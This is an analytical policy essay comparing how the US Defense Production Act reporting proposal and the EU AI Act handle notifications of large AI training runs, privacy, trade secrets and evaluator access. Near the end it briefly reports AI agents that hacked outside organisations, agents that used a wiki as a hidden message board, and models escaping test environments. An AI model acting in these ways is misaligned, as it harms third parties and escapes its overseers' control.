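Supporters of compute monitoring have themselves warned that it could threaten privacy. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, list "threats to personal privacy" first among possible unintended consequences, and list leaks of commercial and strategic information separately. They also warn that governments have little experience with the side effects of such policies.

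As safeguards, the paper proposes that governments exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from their rules, use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs, periodically review which technologies they control, and pair each control with procedural protections. It also recommends research into privacy-preserving ways to monitor workloads. Its authors disagree about which of the policies it describes, if any, would be desirable. Excluding small users matters most for individuals because it keeps their records out of the system, while the other safeguards depend on officials behaving well once they have the data.

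Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that such a system would stay small. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that serious attempts to control AI worldwide would require intrusive surveillance and give great power to whoever ran it. Chips, code and skilled people are widely dispersed, so a regime meant to catch every dangerous project has to watch everyone who might start one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies. Thierer took that discussion as a warning and considered such surveillance worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

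Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which compares AI models to general-purpose tools whose makers cannot know or control every use. A government that insists on safety at the development stage must therefore restrict who may build a model and who may have full access to it. Howard expected such licensing and surveillance to concentrate power in the few organisations that kept access, and preferred to regulate harmful uses. He was more concerned with liberty than with the privacy of personal data, but personal privacy is also at stake if the authorities have to find unlicensed developers.

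The usual reply to the claim that a notification duty invades personal privacy is that high thresholds affect only a few companies. This reply is convincing. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs $70 million, which is more than anyone would spend on a hobby, and Commerce later estimated that its own reporting rule for developers would cover between zero and 15 companies.

The threshold is a weaker answer to Thierer, whose argument is about enforcement, because it limits who must report but not whom a government must check to find developers who should have reported and did not. Under Commerce's 2024 proposal, only a few training runs would have led to a report, but every cloud customer would have supplied a name and address. The obvious fix is to give the checks a threshold too, so that a provider verifies identity only when an account rents, say, hundreds of advanced chips at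 once, which the provider can see from its own billing records. This would fit Sastry and colleagues' recommendation to exclude small users, and would exempt almost all individuals from identity checks as long as the threshold stayed high.

### What happens if the threshold falls

There is a good argument for lowering the compute threshold. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. He cites one estimate that the compute a language model needs for this halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 7 × 10^23 five years later, and would cost roughly $500,000 even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is uncertain. Over five years, the requirement would fall 25-fold at the slowest rate in its range (halving every 13 months)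 and about 2,500-fold at the fastest (every 5.3 months). Kembery also acknowledges that progress may reach a ceiling.

Whether a threshold has to follow this decline depends on its purpose. If a government wants to hear about the most advanced models, it can keep the threshold where it is or raise it. If it is worried about a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, it has to lower the threshold as that ability gets cheaper. The table shows who a lower threshold might cover. It assumes H100 chips at 40% utilisation and scales the cost proportionally from Heim and Koessler's figure.

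| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate computing cost | Who could be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | $70 million | Frontier developers |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | $7 million | Mid-sized AI companies |
| 10^24 | 325 | $700,000 | Start-ups, well-funded university groups |
| 10^23 | 33 | $70,000 | Ordinary university labs, some individuals |

Somewhere in the lower half of the table, the information starts to become personal. A notice from a company with thousands of employees reveals little about any of them, but one from a laboratory with one professor and three students shows the government what four people are working on, possibly years before they publish. Dates and compute totals that would be commercial information for the company are close to personal data for the laboratory.

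Monitoring could also reach small users if developers divided a large run among many sites. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines from 30 providers across three continents. By the standard formula, training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of a 10^26 run. Spreading a frontier run this way is much harder because the chips must exchange large amounts of data over slow connections.

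Suppose, though, that a developer did manage to split a 10^26 run evenly among 100 accounts with different providers. Each account would use 325 chips for 90 days and perform 10^24 operations, so no provider would see anything near the threshold. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together, but that helps only if someone knows they are linked. To find the run, a government would need usage records for every account of that size, including those of universities and start-ups, and would have to work out which accounts belonged together. The natural way to match them is by names, payment details and IP addresses, which Commerce proposed to collect in 2024. Catching this kind of evasion would therefore require much of what Thierer predicted. If a government accepted the risk of missing such a run, it could check only large accounts, where few private individuals appear.

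## How did the first US reporting rule protect what companies told it?

Commerce's cloud proposal would have made providers report on foreign customers, but the department used a different law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to learn what American developers were training. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to let presidents steer industry toward military needs. It allows the government to demand information from companies, but officials commit a crime if they deliberately disclose confidential answers without a finding by the president. Frontier developers reported to Commerce on these terms from January 2024 until the scheme ended a year later.

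### From executive order to survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a *dual-use foundation model*. The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

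Commerce began collecting information before it had written a rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House announced that month that Commerce was already compelling companies to report, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) later concluded that the announcement must have referred to the survey. A comment by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) suggests that the survey required a detailed report rather than a notification, covering benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators, and pauses in development.

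Commerce had used the same power for decades to study industries that matter to defence. Charlie Bullock (2024) explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that these studies were usually one-off efforts that ended in a long assessment. One, in 1994, covered artificial intelligence. Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to such surveys in peacetime because they would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Whether the Act authorised continuous reporting on AI is a separate legal question, but Bullock thought it did.

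### How the reporting process would have worked

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned the survey into a permanent duty. Either of two activities would have triggered it:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

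The Bureau defined training to include both pre-training and later fine-tuning, but it did not explain whether a company should add the two together. The cluster definition in Biden's order covered machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Hamza Chaudhry (2024) quotes that definition in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The Bureau raised the speed and dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading its chips over several well-connected buildings.

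A company that met either condition would have gone through these steps:

| Step | Deadline | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July, 15 October | Runs and clusters under way or planned for the next six months |
| Answers | 30 days after the Bureau sends questions | A detailed report, in a form the Bureau prescribes |
| Corrections | 14 days after the Bureau finds an answer incomplete | A revised answer |
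| Clarifications | 7 days after further questions, with extensions on request | Additional answers |
| Affirmation | The same quarterly dates, for seven quarters after the last activity | A statement that there is nothing to report |

A company that decides in May to start a run on 1 September must notify the Bureau by 15 July, 48 days before the run. If the Bureau sends its questions a week later, the company must answer by 21 August, eleven days before training starts. The Bureau would then have little time to read a security plan and none to ask for corrections. A company that decided on 20 April to begin a month-long run on 1 May could finish before any notification was due, although few would plan a $70 million run at such short notice.

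The notification itself would have revealed little. The company had to identify the planned activity, and the proposal does not require it to state the model's size, its dataset or its expected abilities. The sensitive material would have come with the answers, which had to address four topics:

- training activities under way or planned, including the physical and cyber security that protects them;
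- who owns and who holds the model's weights, and how they are protected;
- the results of *red-team* tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company did about them;
- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that concern national security.

The last topic is open-ended, and the Bureau could also have asked about topics beyond these four. Bullock describes its proposed powers as extremely broad and flexible. The topics did not explicitly include model design or training data, but the Bureau wrote in its explanation of the rule that it needed to know how companies train models to respond to different kinds of inputs. A full answer could describe training methods, which cause the most lasting damage if they leak.

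The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. The annual figure is the minimum per company, because five companies sharing the same total would spend 1,000 hours each, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it the maximum. The Chamber's members still thought the estimate too low. They would have needed contributions from the teams that run the data centres, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, with lawyers supporting each. A broad questionnaire also affects confidentiality by making a company gather its secrets from several teams into one file, which the Chamber does not mention.

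### What section 705(d) protected

The confidentiality clause is section 705(d) of the Act, in the U.S. Code section titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It covers information that the president considers confidential and any information whose supplier requests confidential treatment. Officials may not publish or disclose either unless the president determines that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that wilfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty.

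A company can get this protection by requesting it, without proving that a figure is a trade secret or that its release would cause harm. Under the Bureau's existing regulations, companies would not even have had to ask, because the Bureau promised to treat everything they submitted as confidential, so a start date, a compute total and a security plan would all have had the same protection.

The exception is harder to assess. The Act defines *national defense* to include homeland security, energy production, space and activities directly related to them, so the term extends well beyond the armed forces. If red-team tests showed that a new model could find flaws in the software that controls power grids, a president could plausibly conclude that grid operators need to know and that keeping the results secret harms the national defense. Section 705(d) does not require the government to warn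 the company first, limit the release to the operators, or remove details about how the model works, and it gives the company no way to appeal.

It is also unclear who could make the decision. The statute names the president, but presidents delegate many of their powers under the Act. The Bureau traced its power to collect information to such a delegation but did not say whether the power to release it had also been delegated. This matters to companies because a president is likely to make such a finding rarely, while an agency might do so more routinely.

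The clause also leaves a gap for sharing within the government. Section 705(d) does not define "disclosed", and the statute's history suggests that passing a report to another agency may not count. From 1953 to 1992, the same subsection had a paragraph on information held by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. It barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The general clause lacks that wording. A company could reply that disclosure ordinarily means telling anyone outside the office that collected the information. But the Bureau conducts its surveys at the request of other bodies, including the Defense Department, Homeland Security and NASA, and it justified the AI rule by what "the U.S. Government" as a whole needed to know, so some sharing seems almost certain.

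Section 705(d) also does little to control how officials use reports they are allowed to read. The Bureau that would have received the notifications also runs export controls, and Winston & Strawn, in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, expected the reports to give advance notice of activities the government might want to keep from China. A company might thus have supplied the evidence for restricting its own product. Another section of the Act forbids officials to use confidential information to speculate on commodity exchanges, but it does not mention company shares, which the date of a major model launch would be most likely to affect. Officials who used such a date to trade shares would be subject to the general law on insider trading.

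Summary statistics are a subtler risk. The Bureau has traditionally published assessments of the industries it surveys, and a total from at most 15 respondents could reveal much more about any one of them than a total from hundreds. If the Bureau reported that three companies planned runs totalling 9 × 10^26 operations, a company planning 4 × 10^26 would know that the other two planned 5 × 10^26 between them. Section 705(d) does not set a minimum number of companies that a total must combine before officials may publish it.

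### Could a journalist have requested the reports?

The proposal does not mention FOIA, and this omission worried the trade associations more than the gaps described above. Section 705(d) would most likely still have kept the reports from the public. FOIA's *Exemption 3* covers information that another statute keeps secret, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of material to be withheld. Statutes passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by name, but section 705 dates from 1950.

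Section 705(d) gives the president some discretion, so it may fail the first version of the test. It has a good chance of passing the second, because it identifies the material (confidential information obtained under section 705) and specifies the only finding that permits its release. A requester could object that a company's own request for confidentiality is a weak criterion. A court would probably side with the government, though it would decide the question without deferring to the agency.

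If the argument under Exemption 3 failed, the Bureau could turn to Exemption 4. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of secrecy. The Bureau's promise of confidential treatment provides that assurance. Exemption 4 is weaker in one way, since a company that announces its training compute at launch no longer keeps that figure private. The exemption would still cover most of a detailed report.

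A FOIA exemption generally permits an agency to refuse a request, whereas section 705(d) forbids officials to release the information. The explicit exemption that the associations wanted in the rule would therefore have added less protection than it seems to. Only Congress can create a FOIA exemption, so the Bureau could only have stated that it considered the reports exempt. That would have reassured companies and guided the Bureau's FOIA staff, but a court could still have disagreed.

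### What the commenters asked for

The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Bureau allowed 30 days for comments, the minimum under the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking*.

Three large business groups made similar requests. CCIA (the Computer & Communications Industry Association) and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and the Chamber asked for annual reports only. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. CCIA and the Chamber asked for an exemption from FOIA, while SIIA asked the Bureau to clarify whether there would be one. All three wanted secure storage.

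CCIA and SIIA objected more specifically to having companies send their notifications to a Commerce email address. SIIA said that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email does not help if an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a submission portal like the one the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software security forms, and an isolated system for storage. The proposal required email only for the notifications and affirmations, and let the Bureau choose a channel for the detailed answers. But a list of every planned frontier run in the country would be worth stealing even without those answers. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform, although the advocacy group supported the rule and its quarterly schedule. The complaint about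 email is probably sound, since a supporter of the rule and the companies it would bind both made it.

Both associations also asked for *data minimisation*, meaning that the Bureau should collect only what it needs. SIIA wanted the questions tailored to the national defence concerns in the proposal, and argued that too much data would make the reports less useful to the Bureau. The Act already contains a mild version of this, though it does more to prevent duplicate collection than excessive collection. Before the government uses its power to collect information, someone with authority must define the purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.

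Among the developers that commented, according to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reports, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling. OpenAI went further and asked the Bureau to use the information only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. No leading developer opposed mandatory reporting in principle. The only fundamental objection Bullock describes came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that disputed the use of an emergency statute. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Hodan Omaar (2024) objected to compute as a measure of risk and to the burden on open-source projects, but not to the rule's treatment of secrecy. She noted that it is often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" an open-source project's weights.

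Other commenters wanted the government to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute asked for reports of unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of discovery, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips, backed by identity checks on big domestic cloud customers. It also wanted the raw inputs and outputs of red-team tests, since an average score can hide a rare but catastrophic failure. That concern is fair, but anyone who stole the raw data would get the prompts that worked. Chaudhry's fallback, reporting the range and distribution of results, would show officials the rare failures at much less risk. The institute also asked for profiles of the testers that left out their names but gave their field, experience, certifications and financial ties. Such a profile could easily identify someone in a speciality with only a few dozen experts.

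The think tank IAPS made related proposals in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule, so that the Bureau would learn of sudden breakthroughs, and a voluntary reporting channel for employees and third parties. It also suggested that the Bureau act as a clearing house, sorting safety information and passing it to others who need it. That would have been difficult under section 705(d), which seems to require the president's finding before the Bureau can send a company's confidential answers outside the government. Employee reports raise a different problem, because the right to request confidential treatment belongs to the person who supplies the information. If an engineer reported a company's secrets, the company would have to rely on the Bureau's general promise of confidentiality.

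The industry comments focused mainly on safe storage and public access. Companies worried much more about competitors, thieves or journalists obtaining their reports than about officials reading them. Data minimisation and OpenAI's limit on use are the exceptions, because both would restrict the government itself. None of the three associations asked which other agencies could see the reports, or asked the Bureau to narrow the president's power to release them. CCIA described that power without criticising it.

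Companies had reasons to sound cooperative, though, because they were writing publicly to an agency that rules on export licences, and several had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that industry, along with Republicans, saw Biden's use of the Act as an overreach at the time. The comments are therefore better evidence of which practical changes companies wanted than of how willingly they accepted the duty. They still weaken a later claim that mandatory reporting is unworkable because it exposes trade secrets, since the companies with the most to lose mostly asked for fewer reports and better security.

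### What happened to the rule and the answers

Commerce had not finalised the reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It seems to have let the proposal lapse, since the proposal is not among Commerce's entries in the federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists regulatory actions completed in the 2025 fiscal year. A final rule would have had to include written responses to the public comments. Without one, the Bureau never had to explain how it would handle FOIA requests, whether it would stop using email, or how it would limit what it collected.

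Because of this timing, the system was also never tested on a completed run of the size it was designed for. The Bureau had noted in 2024 that all or virtually all models in use were below its threshold. Grok-3, the first model on Epoch AI's list to exceed it, came out the month after the revocation.

The Bureau still relied on the answers to the January 2024 survey that September, when it proposed that companies which had answered fully should report only changes. It set no date for deleting the answers. It is unclear whether Commerce still has them, but federal agencies may generally destroy records only under schedules approved by the National Archives, so revoking the order would not by itself have erased them. Any release dates in the answers are long past, but descriptions of training methods may still be useful.

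The confidentiality of those answers comes from the Act, so it did not depend on Biden's order. But Congress must keep renewing the Act, and section 705 is not among the few provisions that continue if it lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records a lapse from October to November 2025. During those weeks, a FOIA requester could have argued that no statute still required Commerce to withhold the survey answers. Companies would have had a reasonable reply, because the Act preserves legal rights that arose before it expired, and they had answered on a promise of secrecy. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law against leaks by federal employees, also remained in force. The lapse probably exposed nothing, but a permanent confidentiality clause would have avoided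 the question.

Congress later extended the Act to 30 September 2026, and President Trump used it again the month after the extension (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). According to Axios, he had not invoked it against AI companies as of July 2026. His own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation. While the Act remains in force, a president could order another survey that companies must answer. Companies could again request confidential treatment under section 705(d), but the clause still does not settle which agencies may read their answers.

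## How does the European Union handle early notice and trade secrets?

The American reporting scheme ended in January 2025. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act presumes that such a model is among the most capable and classifies it as a *model with systemic risk*, which brings extra testing and security duties. The Act lets companies keep many secrets from competitors and the public, but gives them very little right to withhold them from the Commission's AI Office.

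### When the two weeks begin

Commerce would have collected notifications on four fixed dates a year, whereas a company in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, under the current text of *Article 52* published by the Commission. A company may learn this long before training ends. *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether they will pass the threshold. Early notice also lets the AI Office prepare for the release, which matters most for models with downloadable weights because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can have a copy.

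Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company should estimate its total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the company should keep checking its actual and expected compute use against the threshold, both during training and afterwards.

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion active parameters, to be trained on 20 trillion tokens. On 1 March it reserves 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a run that will start on 1 April. Its estimate is

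6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

The company now knows that it will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, 17 days before the run starts. At 40% utilisation, the run lasts about 70 days and passes the threshold of 10^25 operations around 30 April. If the duty to notify arose only then, the company would have until 14 May. If a company planned a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and decided halfway through to extend it past the threshold, it would have two weeks from that decision to notify. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

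The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so there is some doubt about models that a company never sells. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Commission takes a broad view and counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run. But a developer that meant to keep a model for internal use could argue that it never had to notify anyone. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

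### What the notice reveals

According to the European Commission, a notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the company estimated it. The company in the example would report 2.4 × 10^25. It would not have to give a release date, the contents of the dataset or the location of the cluster.

The description of the method could reveal more than the compute total. If the company multiplied parameters by tokens and included those figures, the notice would disclose the size of the model and of its dataset, which competitors cannot reliably work out from the total alone. If it multiplied chips by time, the notice would disclose the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the expected utilisation. The guidelines call for a description of the approach and do not explicitly require every input, but Article 52 requires enough information to demonstrate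 that the model meets the threshold. A company worried about leaks would probably be better off using the hardware method, because outsiders can already estimate the size of its clusters and a utilisation figure from before the run is only a forecast.

A company that wants to avoid the systemic-risk classification has to disclose much more. It can argue in its notice that the model, despite the compute used to train it, will not match the most advanced models. The Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and strongly advises companies to add anything else that bears on capability, including the architecture, the number of parameters, how they selected and processed the data, and their training techniques. Some of these details are the trade secrets that would do the most lasting damage if they leaked.

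A company that contests its model's classification still has to meet the extra duties until the Commission accepts its argument. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. Contesting the classification makes most sense for a company well behind the frontier, because the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time.

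### Who can read the documentation

Article 53 of the Act requires companies to document every general-purpose model, including its architecture, training methods, data and compute. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires companies to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers that hold it. The resulting records cover most of what a government would want in a detailed report, and the Act gives different readers access to different parts of them.

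| Reader | What the reader can obtain | Can the company withhold trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Notifications, full documentation, incident reports and, if necessary, the model | No |
| National authorities | Technical documentation, on request | No |
| Companies that build on the model | Information on what the model can and cannot do | Yes, within limits |
| The public | A summary of the training content and a list of systemic-risk models | Yes, within limits |

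Articles 53 and 55 each end with a clause that applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything officials obtain. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the clause in Article 55. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires the Commission, the national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

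European law is better for companies on this point, since it limits collection much as two American trade associations had asked Commerce to do. The limit helps less when a request serves a broad investigation, because more documents are then necessary. The penalties for leaking are weaker, since Article 78 sets none, while Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act allows up to a year in prison for officials. EU officials still have a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which continues after they leave their posts. A company could also sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove its loss.

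Article 78 makes an exception where the EU's trade secrets directive permits disclosure, including for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The exception could matter to employees because, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now has an online tool for whistleblowers and promises to treat their reports confidentially. An engineer who reported a concealed safety failure would have a defence if the report revealed a trade secret.

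Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such public-interest test, so a European requester, unlike an American one, can argue that the public interest justifies releasing a trade secret.

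### The missing public list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. An entry for a model already on sale would reveal little, since researchers such as Epoch AI publish estimates of which models exceed 10^25 operations. An entry for an unreleased model would be far more useful to competitors. If the Commission updated the list as soon as it received a notice, the model in the example could appear in March, before its training had begun. The simplest solution is to add each model on the day of its release, which the clause on trade secrets seems to allow.

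Even a list limited to released models could reveal something about how a company trains. If a model performed as well as the leading ones but never appeared on the list, competitors would suspect either that the company had stayed below 10^25 operations or that the Commission had accepted its arguments. The first would suggest a way to train with less computation, though competitors would still not know the method.

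As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began, the Commission does not seem to have published a list of the models that carry the additional duties. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. The delay does not hurt companies, but it leaves the public with no official way to learn which models these are. Publishing the names of released models would harm few legitimate commercial interests.

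### From documents to the model itself

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to compel companies to cooperate. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, exactly what the company has to supply and by when. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives, either to assess compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

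Neither article lets a company refuse because the information is a trade secret. The Commission can fine companies for giving misleading answers, denying access to a model, or breaking the Act's other rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company can still dispute whether a request is necessary, and because the request must state its purpose, the company has something specific to challenge.

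*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the details of access. Each decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model, the conditions and the time limit. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it can include the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

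The Commission can require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This is sensible because a company that could see the test questions could train its model to pass them. But access logs are one of the main ways to detect theft. If an evaluator's account were compromised while the logs were off, the company might not notice somebody copying the weights. An independent log that neither the evaluators nor the model's developers could read during the test would reduce both risks. The regulation allows logging to continue where it does not threaten the evaluation, but it does not require an independent log.

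The regulation also does not specify whether the weights may leave the company's computers. Under Article 78, officials will struggle to show that they need a copy if they can run their tests on the company's premises. The company has less control over continuous data, because the Commission can define how, and for how long, the company supplies information in real time through a programming interface. The Commission may first invite the company to propose another method.

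### How the rules bind outside experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally selects them through an open call, but it can directly appoint members of its scientific panel of 60 independent specialists. The implementing regulation requires each expert to declare any interests, commit to confidentiality and follow Article 78's rules on necessity, cybersecurity and deletion. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before the appointment, and can end the appointment if that security later proves inadequate.

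The Commission must also consider whether experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply, since many people who can test a frontier model have worked for or with a developer. The company under evaluation can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the choice.

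Trade secrets are less protected after an expert's work ends. Experts must stay independent throughout their appointment, and their duty of secrecy continues afterwards, but the regulation does not stop them from joining a competitor the following month. They could not lawfully pass on a training method they had seen, though it would be difficult to prove that they had used it in their new job.

The Commission had published a draft in March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April. The draft gave companies 14 days to answer preliminary findings against them, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version gives them at least 21. CMS, a law firm, drew companies' attention to the breadth of the access powers and recommended that they prepare early. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that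 the draft already covered source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and changes to the system's state. The powers remained broad in the final version, and the extra week to respond does not limit what officials can see.

### When another company sees the file

Trade secrets can also reach a competitor through an enforcement case. Suppose the Commission plans to fine company A for poor security, and its evidence includes company B's security plan. A has a right to defend itself, which is hard to do without seeing the evidence, but B does not want A to read the plan.

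The implementing regulation handles this conflict in two stages. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, company A can obtain the documents they mention, with B's confidential passages redacted. A small group of A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can then read the whole file without redactions. A must name these people in advance, and none of them may be its employees. They may not show the documents to A or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the file at its offices. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document even from this group if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need for it.

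Company B has to act to protect its own secrets. The Commission can set a deadline for B to mark them, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If B misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, B has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before releasing anything, which gives B a short time to ask a court to intervene.

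Company B thus gets the warning that section 705(d) does not require, but the European procedure still gives more people access to confidential information and relies on them to keep it secret. The regulation does not forbid A's outside experts from taking jobs with A or another company in the same markets within three years of the investigation's end, but an expert who does so must report it and give assurances about access and secrecy.

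Cases may also keep sensitive documents in the Commission's files for a long time. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, and court proceedings can extend it further. Officials can reasonably say they still need the evidence during this time, so Article 78's duty to delete may have little effect for years.

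### The first requests

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies supplied information without formal orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still its first choice, with the new powers reserved for cases where dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The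 questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients.

The best-known developers may not have received formal requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission left out some companies because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) adds that the Commission would not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a spokesman refused to say when OpenAI filed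 it. The date would have shown whether OpenAI met its duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, so withholding it protected the company from public criticism more than it protected a trade secret.

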